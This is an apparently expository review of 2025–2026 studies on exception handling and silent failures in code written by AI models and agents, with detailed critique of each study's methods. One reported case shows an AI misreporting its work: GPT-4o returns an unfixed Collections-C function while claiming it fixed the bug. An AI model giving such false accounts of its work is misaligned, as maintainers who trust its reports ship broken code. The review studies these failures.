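Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, tested three models on 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Of these changes, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. GPT-4o, Ministral3 14B and Qwen3-Coder 30B each received the file as it was before the change and the programmer's description of the change. The researchers put the model's code into the project, ran the Clang analyzer and, where possible, the project's tests, and then inspected every patch by hand.

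| Issue found by static analysis | Human | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Unsafe cast | 34 | 64 | 72 | 9 |
| Name that doesn't exist | 0 | 31 | 50 | 20 |
| Syntax or semantic error | 0 | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| Empty or partial code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 44 |
| All issues, including rarer types | 61 | 159 | 195 | 97 |

A null dereference is an attempt to use the memory behind a null pointer, which happens when a program skips a check like the one `newGraph` needed. The human patches had the most null dereferences, but this doesn't mean the models were more careful, because Clang finds few such faults in code that is empty or doesn't compile. Qwen3-Coder returned empty or partial code for 44 changes, so its count is close to meaningless. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o, with 18, and the human patches, with 23. It gives no sign that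 GPT-4o omitted null checks more often than the projects' maintainers. GPT-4o's larger total of faults comes mostly from unsafe casts (treating one type of data as another) and code that could not compile.

One of the changes shows a model leaving out a check that the task hinted at. In the library Collections-C, a hash table (a structure that looks up values by key) compared each stored key with the one requested, and crashed if a stored key was null. The description reported a bug that occurred when a null key was already in the table. The human fix tested the stored key first, so that the program skipped the comparison if it was null:

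```c
if (rk && table->key_cmp(rk, key) == 0)
```

GPT-4o returned the function unchanged, along with a claim that it had fixed the problem. It cited two public copies of the library, both from before the fix. Across the study, 5 of its 16 citations pointed to the buggy version of the code. A model that has learned the version without the check may reproduce it, in which case the omission comes from the training data and not from a general tendency to skip checks.

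The projects' own tests did not reliably detect such omissions. GPT-4o's patches passed the tests in 124 of the 143 cases where the suite could run. Manual inspection found only 69 of its 212 patches correct, where the 212 include patches that did not compile or had no tests. Programmers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

### What a silent prompt measures

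A LeetCode or contest problem normally guarantees that its inputs will stay within stated limits. A solution that relies on these limits is correct, and a check for inputs outside them would be over-defensive by the definition used here. Chong, Yao and Neamtiu count such checks in the human LeetCode solutions as a strength. The checks are useful only if someone later copies the function into a program that doesn't guarantee the same limits, and the benchmark has no data on how often that happens.

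CoderEval is closer to real work because its reference solutions include checks that depend on the surrounding project, such as whether a global setting is on. But one method and a few lines of context don't always show that the setting exists, so a model given only those may leave out a check that a tool reading the whole project might write.

Testing with a short prompt also measures what a model does by default, which can differ greatly from what it is able to do, as Ren and colleagues found when they added a sentence about exceptions to their prompt. Programmers who know the risk might add that sentence, but those who rely on the model to think of it won't. The default matters most for the second group, so an experiment whose prompts don't mention exceptions is still useful as long as the paper describes the result as default behavior.

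Changes to real projects supply the context that benchmarks lack, but bug fixes often leave little room to omit error handling. The median bug fix in the 212 changes was 4 lines long, and most null checks were already in the file. New features would be a better test because the model has to decide which failures to expect, but the sample had only 25 of them, with a median length of 15 lines.

All of these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the main comparisons mostly judged a single answer. Current coding agents can run their code, read the error and try again. That should remove crashes on the inputs an agent tries, such as a graph with 10 points, but an agent that never tries −1 would still miss the fault in `newGraph`.

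A fairer test would ask for the same function three times: with no mention of failures, with a specification of how to handle bad input, and inside a project whose other functions already follow a rule for reporting errors. Running each version with injected faults would then show what the caller receives. If error handling were missing only from the first version, the main cause would be the prompt. Omissions that persisted in the other two would mean the model was not using the information in the prompt or project.

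## Finding broad and silent handlers in AI-written commits

Experiments with set tasks show what a model writes when asked, but programmers may edit or reject that code before it enters a project. To study the code that does enter projects, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched public GitHub projects for commits that AI tools had written or helped to write. Their current dataset has 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars. The commits come from five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and change production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Liu and colleagues have revised their counts since the paper's first version, and the older figures still circulate.

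### Tying a warning to a commit

Git, the software that records a project's history, stores an author and a message with every commit. Liu and colleagues counted a commit as AI-written if either contained an explicit marker, such as a bot's account name, an AI tool's email address or a "Co-authored-by" line naming the tool. They then ran static analysis tools, including Pylint and ESLint, on each affected file as it was before and after the commit.

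Inserting a line near the top of a file changes the line number of every warning below it. Liu and colleagues therefore treated a warning from before the commit and one from after it as the same if they had the same rule and message and were on the same or a nearby line. They counted a warning as introduced if it appeared only after the commit and was on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before the commit.

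Suppose a commit wraps the working lines of `load_timeout` in a `try` block and adds `except Exception:` with `return 30`. Pylint reports a new broad catch on a line the commit added, so the commit introduced it. An older broad catch further down the file moves by a few lines, but its warning matches one from before the commit, so it doesn't count.

The method would miss some cases, such as a commit that deletes only the `raise` from a broad catch that logs and re-raises. The handler now swallows exceptions, but Pylint's new warning points to the `except` line, which the commit did not touch. Conversely, if a commit moves a function with a broad catch to another file, the method would record one fixed issue and one introduced issue, even though the handler is unchanged.

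### The most frequent warning

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 introduced issues. Broad exception handling was the most frequent, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python. The table shows the five most frequent rules in Python.

| Rule | Share of Python issues | Issues introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Broad catch | 14.9% | 41,374 |
| Unused function argument | 8.8% | 24,357 |
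| Undefined name | 8.6% | 23,856 |
| Protected member used from outside its class | 7.1% | 19,796 |
| Unused import | 6.3% | 17,376 |

All 41,374 cases are in Python, because a JavaScript `catch` can't name a type, so the figure doesn't cover the JavaScript and TypeScript code. The ranking also depends on how the tools divide their rules. Unused arguments and unused imports add up to 41,733, so broad handlers would have ranked second if a single rule covered unused names.

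The total works out to about 14 broad handlers per 100 commits. However, 25,740 commits, or 8.5%, introduced a code smell of any kind, so at least 91% added no broad handler that the method could detect. Liu and colleagues measured issues per commit and the share of commits with issues. They did not divide by the number of handlers or lines, so it's unclear whether the assistants usually catch exceptions broadly or just write many handlers.

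The 41,374 cases also include good handlers, like the one in the server loop, so the total is an upper limit on the number of silent handlers among them. The number that hide a failure is unknown.

Silent handlers matter because they can hide bugs such as undefined names (third in the table), as a broad catch did with the misspelled `setings`. In Firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites, Devin added a call that passed `cache=cache` in a method where `cache` was not defined. The maintainer later removed the argument. If the call had been inside a `try` block with a silent fallback, the method would have returned the fallback every time, without showing a `NameError`.

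### An empty handler in ArchiveBox

ArchiveBox is a program for saving copies of web pages, with more than 27,000 stars. In one commit, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) rewrote how ArchiveBox loads the stored information about a page, and the new code contained a bare catch with `pass`. The following sketch shows the pattern but isn't ArchiveBox's exact code:

```python
metadata = {}
try:
    with open(index_path) as f:
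        metadata = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program continues with empty metadata, so the rest of the code can't distinguish a damaged record from a page with no record.

Liu and colleagues also noted that the new code called `open` without specifying a text encoding, the scheme that turns bytes into characters. Python then uses the computer's default, which varies between systems. In the sketch, a page title with accented letters could load on one computer and raise a decoding error on another, where the bare catch would hide the error and leave no record of it. A user would report missing metadata on only one machine.

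A later commit fixed the handler within hours. Its title, "fix: address PR review comments from cubic-dev-ai", refers to an AI code reviewer, so an automated review probably prompted the fix. In the dataset, this handler counts as an issue that Claude Code introduced and did not survive.

### How long the issues last

To measure survival, Liu and colleagues looked for each introduced issue in the latest version of its repository. They matched issues by rule and a little surrounding code, because line numbers change, and followed renamed files. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. An earlier version of the paper gave 24.2%.

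This rate covers every kind of issue, from broad handlers to unused imports, so it doesn't show how long handlers in particular last. A linter can remove an unused import automatically, but to narrow a broad catch, a programmer has to work out which exceptions the code can raise. Handlers could therefore survive more often than the average issue.

An issue that disappears has not necessarily been repaired, because all the issues in a file count as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file. The rate differed little by age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This may be because most issues that go away do so early, as in ArchiveBox, and the rest tend to stay. But the older and newer issues come from different commits, and the mix of tools and projects changed over the period.

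### Checking the warnings by hand

Two of the researchers independently inspected a random sample of 100 introduced issues. They discarded one because they lacked the context to judge it, and after settling their disagreements they considered 85 of the other 99 to be real, a precision of 85.9%. With a sample this small, the true value could plausibly be from 78% to 91%. Their agreement before discussion was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.851).

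They also report a recall of 100%, but only because the sample consisted entirely of cases that the tools had flagged. If broad handlers were as common in the sample as in the full dataset, they made up only eight or nine of the 99 issues, too few to estimate the precision of the rule that detects them.

The survival check is harder to reconcile with the main result. The published precision of 86.7%, recall of 81.2% and accuracy of 84.8% are possible only if the method classed 45 of the 99 issues as surviving and the researchers classed 48. Both counts are nearly half the sample, compared with a survival rate of 22.7% in the full dataset. Liu and colleagues drew the issues from commits whose AI origin they had already verified, so many may have come from the same few commits. Such a lopsided sample would explain the gap, but it would also make the precision figures less certain than the sample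 size suggests.

A check of Git records and commit messages confirmed that the authorship markers had been read correctly in 99 of 100 sampled commits. The remaining commit was in a repository that was no longer available. A programmer may still have written or edited part of a marked commit.

### What marked commits leave out

Liu and colleagues did not compare the AI commits with human ones, so their figures can't show that assistants write more broad handlers than people do. They considered a human control group unreliable because programmers often use AI without leaving a marker. Unmarked commits would include an unknown amount of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

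Marked commits are also a small part of all commits. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 of their 589,798 commits, or 2.93%, were explicitly marked as using AI. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, which could reflect more use of AI, more disclosure or both. Nobody knows how much AI-written code the other commits contain, or whether it resembles the marked code. An agent that commits its own work usually leaves a marker, but a programmer who pastes in one function and rewrites its handler doesn't, so the dataset probably leans towards code that people edited less.

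The AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells and removed 439,817, a net reduction of 7,069. Quoting only the number introduced would give the impression that the assistants were steadily making these projects worse. However, the balance is biased toward fixes, because a removed warning counted wherever it was in the file, while a new one counted only on a changed line. Deleting a function also counted as fixing all its smells. The published balance covers all smells together, so the assistants could have removed thousands of unused imports while adding broad handlers.

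### Whole projects built with Cursor

Commits to existing projects mix a model's habits with those of the people who wrote the surrounding code. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, avoided this by using Cursor, an AI code editor, to build ten projects from scratch. The projects, which included an online shop, a social media app and a course management system, averaged 16,965 lines of code. One researcher asked Cursor for one feature at a time, tested it and reported any faults back, but wrote no code by hand. In the researchers' own manual tests, the projects met an average of 91% of their requirements.

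SonarQube reported 4,805 issues in the ten projects. Kashif and colleagues removed 1,612 as false positives because they contradicted the documentation of the technology in use. They classified 333 of the remaining 3,193 (10.4%) as exception-handling issues, the third-largest of 11 categories. If none of the removed warnings concerned exceptions, the share before filtering was 6.9%.

The category includes empty and overly general catches, but the two examples that Kashif and colleagues describe in detail involve throwing an overly general exception. In the course system, written in Java, a class throws a plain `RuntimeException` for every kind of failure, whether a record is missing, a user lacks permission or a request breaks a business rule. The social media app also throws one when someone tries to react to a non-friend's post, with the message "You can only react to posts from your friends".

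The message is clear to a person, but a caller that wants to treat a permission failure differently from a missing record has to inspect the wording. If it catches `RuntimeException` instead, it also catches most programming mistakes. Raising a general exception in one place therefore makes later programmers or models more likely to write a broad catch elsewhere. Pylint's broad-catch rule checks only handlers, so an equivalent fault in Python would not be included in Liu and colleagues' count of 41,374.

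The other example is a JavaScript file in the social media app, where several functions send requests to a server inside a `try` block and the `catch` only rethrows the same error. This is the mildest form of over-defensive handling, since deleting the `try` and `catch` wouldn't change the program's behavior. Kashif and colleagues count the category as a violation of "fail fast", the principle that a program should report a failure as soon as it happens. An empty `catch` violates that principle, but a handler that rethrows immediately doesn't delay the report. The total of 333 therefore includes both faults that hide errors and faults that only add unnecessary code.

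Kashif and colleagues have no human control either, and they cite earlier research that found exception-handling issues to be among the most common and costly in human-written systems. They let Cursor choose the model automatically, so the results can't be attributed to any one model. The findings also depend on the static analysis tool. CodeScene, a second tool they ran, reported 1,305 issues in nine categories, none of them about exceptions.

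### Handlers that no test runs

A handler can look reasonable and still be wrong, like the one in `save_timeout` that returned `True` when the disk was full. The most direct way to find out is to run it. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests run the handlers in pull requests from five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. Of the pull requests that changed ordinary code, 50.4% included no changes to tests.

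Dipongkor and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on merged pull requests and recorded which added lines ran at least once. They obtained results for 1,664 pull requests in Python and 213 in Java. They labelled each added line by the kind of statement it contained and calculated the share that no test had run. The table gives these miss rates. Its last column is a rough correction, explained below.

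| Kind of added line | Java: lines | Java: missed | Python: lines | Python: missed | Python: missed, files that tests loaded (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% | 54% |
| Throw or raise | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% | 57% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% | 31% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% | 37% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% | 11% |
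| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% | 10% |

Tests missed 81.0% of the added try-catch lines in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure is 37 of only 43 lines. In Java, tests missed only about one assignment in six. The contrast between try-catch and other statements looks much weaker in Python, where tests missed most lines of every common kind. Python tests missed `continue` statements, which skip to the next round of a loop, even more often than try-catch lines (90.2% of 204).

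The Python rates are high partly because tests never loaded many of the files. An `import` line at the top of a Python file runs as soon as a test loads the file, yet tests missed 58.4% of the added import lines. Every other line in an unloaded file also counts as missed. The estimates in the last column adjust for this by dividing the share of lines that ran by the 41.6% of import lines that ran. This assumes that each kind of statement is spread over loaded and unloaded files in the same way as imports. For ordinary statements, the Python estimates are close to the Java rates, and error handling stands out in both languages.

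The try-catch figure probably covers mostly the lines that open the blocks, `try:` and `except Exception:`, because Dipongkor and colleagues labeled each line by the innermost piece of syntax around it. The `return 30` in a silent fallback would count as a return, and a logging call as a method call. A `try:` line runs whenever the program reaches it, but an `except` line runs only after a failure. The 54% estimate for Python is about what one would expect if tests ran most of the `try:` lines and almost none of the `except` lines. In Java, a line with only `try {` normally produces no instructions for the coverage tool to record, so the 43 lines are probably mostly `catch` lines. That may be why try-catch was the only category that tests missed more often in Java than in Python.

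If a test suite never runs an agent's error handler, passing the suite is no evidence that the handler works. The miss rate doesn't measure how many handlers are faulty, though, because a correct handler for a full disk also goes untested unless someone injects the fault. People may skip that work as often as agents do, but Dipongkor and colleagues had no human-written pull requests to compare with. Their 34 Python repositories were typical of the Python projects in the full dataset, while their Java results come from only 10 repositories, which were smaller and less popular than the dataset's Java projects.

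## Comparing AI-written with human-written code

The counts from AI-written commits, Cursor projects and agents' pull requests did not compare the AI-written code with human-written code chosen to resemble it. Two studies that did make this comparison seem to contradict each other. Parris, who built the AIRA scanner for code that fails quietly, found more suppressed exceptions in AI-written files than in human-written ones. A much larger study of Python and Java functions concluded that improper exception handling was characteristic of the human code. Whether the studies disagree depends on how each chose its code and what its rules flagged.

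### What makes two samples comparable

The AI and human samples need the same mix of languages. General catches were far more common in the C# projects that de Pádua and Shang examined than in the Java ones, so an AI sample with more C# than the human sample would make the model look careless even if it handled exceptions exactly as people do.

Longer code has more room for faults, so differences in length can affect these comparisons. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones and searched the added lines for security smells such as hard-coded passwords. At least one smell appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one, and the difference in smells per line was negligible.

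Projects also differ from one another, even when the same people and tools are behind them. In his first study, Parris scanned six business systems whose developers used AI tools, the environment in which he first noticed code failing quietly. Suppressed exceptions were the most common problem, with 1,239 of 4,120 findings. The largest system had 1.12 high-severity findings per file, while the other five together had 0.42. That gap is wider than the overall gap between AI and human code that he reported later, so a comparison across projects can easily mistake a difference between projects for a difference between authors. (The six-system study had no human control and says nothing about that difference itself.)

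The safest control is therefore human code from the same project. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They then looked for human code in the same repository and language, starting in the same directory, whose length was within 20% of the AI code's. If nothing fitted, they took the code closest in length. They found controls for 36,855 pieces of code smaller than a file and 7,471 whole files.

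A few projects can dominate a sample, so researchers often cap the number of files from each repository. The cap has to apply to both the AI-written and the human-written samples.

Matching on date is harder, because recent code is less certain to be human-written. Mao and colleagues took their controls from before the first visible AI commit in each repository. That code is very likely human, but it is always older than the AI code in the same repository. Kraishan took human pull requests from the same repositories and the same months as the agents' work, December 2024 to July 2025. This removes the difference in age, but the human sample probably contains some unmarked AI code, which tends to hide real differences between human and AI code.

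Researchers can at least check human baselines for AI-written code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used tests from two long-established Python projects, Django and pandas, as its human baseline. A search of pull request descriptions found 32 that disclosed AI use, all from January 2026 or later. Only 2 of the 351 sampled Django tests were written after the project adopted its AI disclosure policy, and excluding the disclosed tests changed the scores by less than 0.1%. The search could not detect undisclosed AI use, but this is less likely because most of the tests are old.

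Running the same tool on both samples doesn't guarantee a fair result either, because its errors may be more common in one sample. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, argue that a linter's false alarms affect every author equally and so cancel out in comparisons, though they accept that a rule's accuracy can vary with an author's style. Flagging a broad catch in a server loop is a false alarm, and mature human projects may contain more such loops than functions written on request. ESLint's rule on empty blocks skips any block with a comment, so it could miss more empty blocks in AI-written files, where Mao and colleagues found a higher proportion of comments.

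### More suppressed exceptions in AI-written files

Parris began his comparison with a pilot of 300 AI-written and 300 human files, each sample split equally between Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The AI files came from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. The human files came from repositories whose last commit was before January 2022.

The AI files had 80 high-severity findings (0.267 per file) and the human files had 61 (0.203 per file). On the exception-handling check, the AI files had 61 failures and the human files had 43. The rates of high-severity findings were about the same in Python, at 0.11 per AI file and 0.12 per human file. In JavaScript, the AI rate was about three times the human rate (0.54 against 0.17).

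TypeScript showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 0.15 for AI files and 0.32 for human files, but mainly because of the one human file that dominated the counts. Without it, the human rate falls to 0.10, below the AI rate. The TypeScript controls came from only six repositories, and when Parris repeatedly drew six AI repositories at random, their average matched or exceeded the corrected human average 51% of the time. The pilot therefore shows no reliable difference in TypeScript.

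Removing that file would also raise the overall AI excess from 1.3 times to about 2 times. Parris reports this check only for TypeScript, where the result had gone against his hypothesis, so a similar file could have caused the JavaScript result. The overall AI excess also depends on counting only high-severity findings, because the human files had more findings across all severities (279 against 252).

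To address these problems, he rebuilt the human sample from files in GitHub pull requests. He collected 1,636 candidates, matched them to the AI files by language and size, and allowed at most four human files from each repository. The final comparison had 955 AI files and 955 human files.

| Measure | AI-written | Human-written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 135 | 279 | – |
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |
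| – JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| – Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| – TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| Failures, exception handling | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |
| Failures, unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 | 0.83 |
| Failures, scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 | 0.94 |
| Failures, ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 | 0.94 |

Findings and failures seem to be counted in different units. In the six-system study, every low-severity finding came from the fallback check. In the replication, the AI files had 65 low-severity findings but only 33 failures of that check. Each failure is therefore probably one file that failed a check, however many lines the scanner flagged in it. If so, about 28% of the AI files and 19% of the human files suppressed at least one exception. In the pilot, the shares would be 20% and 14%, the same ratio of about 1.4.

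This ratio is a better guide to exception handling than the headline figure of 1.80, which combines several checks and depends on the scanner's rule-of-thumb severity ratings. It is also the most consistent result across the two studies, although both drew their AI files from the same dataset. The background-task result makes it unlikely that the scanner simply flags AI code more often. AI and human code had similar results for fallbacks and return values, which fits less well with Parris's preferred explanation, that training rewards models for code that appears to work.

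### Weak points in the AIRA comparison

Parris, working alone, formed the hypothesis while watching AI agents add silent handlers to his systems, then derived the checks from it, built the scanner and ran the comparison. Rules derived from faults in AI code may detect those faults better than they detect the ways people hide errors. Reviewers could test this by labelling a sample of handlers from both AI and human code without knowing who wrote them, but Parris reports no such check.

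The cap of four files per repository can't have applied to the AI sample, which has 955 files from 135 repositories, an average of seven each. Files from the same project share conventions, so a few projects with many silent handlers could account for part of the gap between 28% and 19%, which would be far too large to attribute to chance if every file were independent. The high-severity rate for AI files also rose from 0.267 in the pilot to 0.435 in the replication, a bigger change than the pilot's difference between AI and human code.

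The files weren't matched by project or type of software either. If agents wrote more code that talks to networks and databases while people wrote more self-contained libraries, the AI-written files would need more handlers, and agents would have more chances to get them wrong. De Pádua and Shang found no statistically significant difference between applications and libraries in human-written Java and C# code, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out for other languages.

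Parris chose the replication's human files using filters that excluded marked AI code, but states no cut-off date, so some of those files may contain unmarked AI code. If they do, the true gap is larger than the measured one. People may also have written some of the files in agents' pull requests, with the agent only editing them, in which case some of the handlers counted as AI-written are human-written.

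He also groups all agents together. Kraishan, who used the same AIDev dataset, found that within 90 days projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of human ones. If agents differ this much in exception handling, the overall result for AI code depends on which agents wrote the files.

### More general catches in human-written functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) reported an opposing result in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. They compared human and AI versions of 507,044 functions, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java, from 16,928 public repositories. People almost certainly wrote the human versions, which came from CodeSearchNet, a collection that GitHub published in 2019, before AI coding assistants were in common use.

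Each function had a docstring, a short description of its purpose. An existing dataset contained versions that ChatGPT had written from these docstrings, using the gpt-3.5-turbo model of April 2023. Cotroneo and colleagues added versions by DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion), giving these two models the first line of each function as well as its docstring. This controls for the task more tightly than matching files can, because the human and the three models all wrote the same function.

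They checked the Python code with Pylint and the Java code with PMD, another static analysis tool. They then sorted the rules into six classes from Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by the kind of change that would fix them. The classes are assignment, algorithm, interface, checking, timing, and the structure of functions and classes. "Checking" covers faulty validation and error handling, so it includes empty catch blocks but also missing timeouts. They put a Python rule about raising exceptions under "algorithm". No class measures exception handling alone, so the evidence has to come from individual rules.

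Three figures support the conclusion that people handled exceptions worse than the models did. PMD found 9,749 general catches in the human Java functions. Pylint found 10,108 places in the human Python functions where a new exception was raised without a link to the original. Semgrep, a security scanner, reported 13,157 cases of "improper check for unusual or exceptional conditions" in human Python, against 1,539 for ChatGPT and 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The chart shows zero for DeepSeek-Coder, which probably means that the category wasn't among its ten most common, since every nonzero count in the Python chart is at least 1,065.

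The human functions were also about twice as long as the AI ones, so the choice of denominator matters. For general catches in Java, Cotroneo and colleagues give a count only for people. Improta and colleagues, in their extension of the study, list the five most frequent warnings for people and for each model. General catches appear only in the human list, so each model's count of them can't be higher than the count for its fifth most frequent warning. The table shows these limits as approximate rates per line.

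| Author of the Java functions | Average lines | General catches | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13.38 | 9,749 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT | 8.42 | at most about 7,000 | at most 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.70 | at most about 9,000 | at most 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.14 | at most about 6,000 | at most 4.4 |

People wrote more general catches per function than any of the models. Per line, the limits are too loose to tell whether people or models wrote more. The Semgrep category has counts for two models, and the human rate falls between them. Human Python had about 3.6 cases per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.8 for ChatGPT and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

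Other warnings in the same data suggest that the models' code handles exceptions worse. DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions had about 14,000 calls to `printStackTrace`, which prints an exception's traceback and which programmers normally use inside a `catch` block. The human-written functions had at most 9,749, in twice as many lines. If a handler prints the traceback and carries on, the caller doesn't find out about the exception, but Cotroneo and colleagues count these calls as leftover debugging code.

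Improta and colleagues added 280,518 functions in C, and found 17,010 cases where DeepSeek-Coder ignored a return value it should have checked. The code written by people, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B each had between 4,360 and 7,583 warnings in the whole "checking" class. DeepSeek-Coder therefore left out far more error checks than people did.

### Do the rules explain the conflict?

The two comparisons overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Parris scanned Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the general catches that Cotroneo and colleagues counted were in Java. Python is the only language in both, and there the linter warning that stands out in the human code concerns something quite different from a suppressed exception. It flags handlers like this one, a version of the specific catch for `load_timeout` without `from err` at the end:

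```python
    except FileNotFoundError:
        raise SettingsError(f"No file at {path}; run setup first")
```

The missing link makes the traceback slightly less clear, but the caller still learns that the file is missing. A silent fallback that returns 30 doesn't trigger this rule because it raises nothing, so programmers who report failures to callers have more chances to trigger it than those who swallow every exception. The human total could be high because people raise new exceptions more often, which would agree with Parris's result.

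The Semgrep category is closer to a missing error path than to a swallowed exception. Both studies could be right if people leave out more checks while models suppress more of the exceptions they catch. Cotroneo and colleagues don't name the rule behind the count, so it isn't clear which omissions they counted.

### Do the samples explain it?

A model writing a function from a docstring of about 25 words or symbols has no surrounding project, and so no information about whether a caller already handles a failure or whether the program must keep running after one. It may reasonably write no handler, which leaves nothing for a linter that looks for bad handlers to flag. An agent working in a repository writes code that opens files and calls other services, and it may copy the handlers it finds there. Models could therefore write fewer bad handlers in isolated functions than in repository files.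 Neither study reports how many handlers each author wrote, which is needed to test this.

Mao and colleagues offer partial evidence from a comparison of AI and human code in the same repositories. GitHub's CodeQL scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. But a larger share of the AI alerts concerned uncaught exceptions and a problem close to swallowed exceptions, where the program detected an error but did not act on it.

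Because the AI code had fewer alerts overall, it would have more exception alerts per 1,000 lines only if their share of its alerts were more than 1.35 times the share in human code. The result therefore supports Parris on the mix of faults, but doesn't show whether a maintainer would find more exception-handling faults in AI code.

The effect of model generation is harder to test. ChatGPT's functions date from April 2023, while the agents in AIDev worked mostly in 2025. However, Mao and colleagues found the tilt towards exception problems in code that programmers attributed mostly to ChatGPT and similar general-purpose models, so it isn't confined to coding agents. Their sample runs to the end of 2025 and covers many versions of those models, so it is weak evidence against an effect of model generation. Improta and colleagues also gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, 600 tasks chosen because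 earlier code for them had many issues, and it produced defects on about two thirds of them. They give no separate figure for exception handling, and results on tasks chosen for their difficulty can't show how the model would compare with people on ordinary ones.

The age of the code probably affects the larger study's results for human code. CodeSearchNet draws on popular projects, where programmers add handlers over the years as users report crashes. Some general catches may be left over from emergency fixes. The AI version of each function is a first draft that no user has run, so the study's comparison of human and AI code also compares maintained code with new code.

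The age of the human code seems to matter less to Parris's result. His pilot used repositories inactive since before 2022 and his replication used pull requests with no stated cut-off date, but the ratio on the exception check was about 1.4 in both. Project type could still affect the ratio, because he didn't control for it in either study.

The AIRA scanner is open source and Cotroneo and colleagues published their functions, so someone could test this directly by running the scanner on the human and AI versions of the Python functions and counting all the handlers as well as the flagged ones. If the scanner found more suppressed exceptions in the AI versions, the difference in rules would explain most of the conflict. If it found more in the human versions, the conflict would have to come from a difference between the samples: isolated functions versus whole files, older models versus newer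 ones, or code maintained for years versus a first draft.

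## Comparing models and coding tools

A figure for "AI-written code" is an average over many models and tools and may not be accurate for any of them. A fair comparison requires giving each one the same tasks at about the same time and counting the same faults. Few studies do this for error handling, and those that do measure different things, from whether a script contains any handler to how often a linter finds one particular mistake.

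### Scripts for building sites

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, tested what happens when construction workers ask a model for safety tools, such as a scaffold load calculator, and use the code without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 prompts, 50 each in the style of a safety manager, a hurried foreman and a worker who leaves out necessary numbers. Three small, cheap models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every prompt, producing 450 Python scripts. Uddin ran each script in isolation with a five-second limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged, among other things, whether each script had defensive logic, such as a `try` block, to catch bad data.

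| Model | Scripts that ran | Scripts with error handling | Running scripts with wrong safety logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% | 21.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.7% | 3.3% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o-mini included error handling in only 5 of its 150 scripts, compared with 35 for Claude and 32 for Gemini. The three rates differed by more than chance would explain on Cochran's Q, a test for comparing yes-or-no rates measured on the same prompts (Q = 27.30, p < 0.001). The difference comes from GPT-4o-mini, as Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.787).

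Uddin describes an inverse relationship between how often a model's scripts ran and how well they handled errors, but Gemini did well on both, so the pattern rests on the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o-mini. Error handling would also do little for the pass rate in his setup, because he told every model to hard-code realistic test values and never ask the user for input. Each script therefore ran only on values its own model had picked, and a handler for bad input had nothing to catch. Uddin attributes Claude's failures to syntax errors, which a handler in the same script can't catch because Python parses the whole file before running any of it. A broad catch could even raise the pass rate without improving the script, since a program that catches its own failure and prints a message ends normally.

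GPT-4o-mini's low rate is therefore not clearly a fault. Checking for bad inputs is close to over-defensive when a script's inputs are fixed, although the check would be useful if the foreman later edited the numbers. The measure also doesn't depend on what a handler does, so a version of `load_timeout` that silently returns 30 would score the same as one that reports the missing file.

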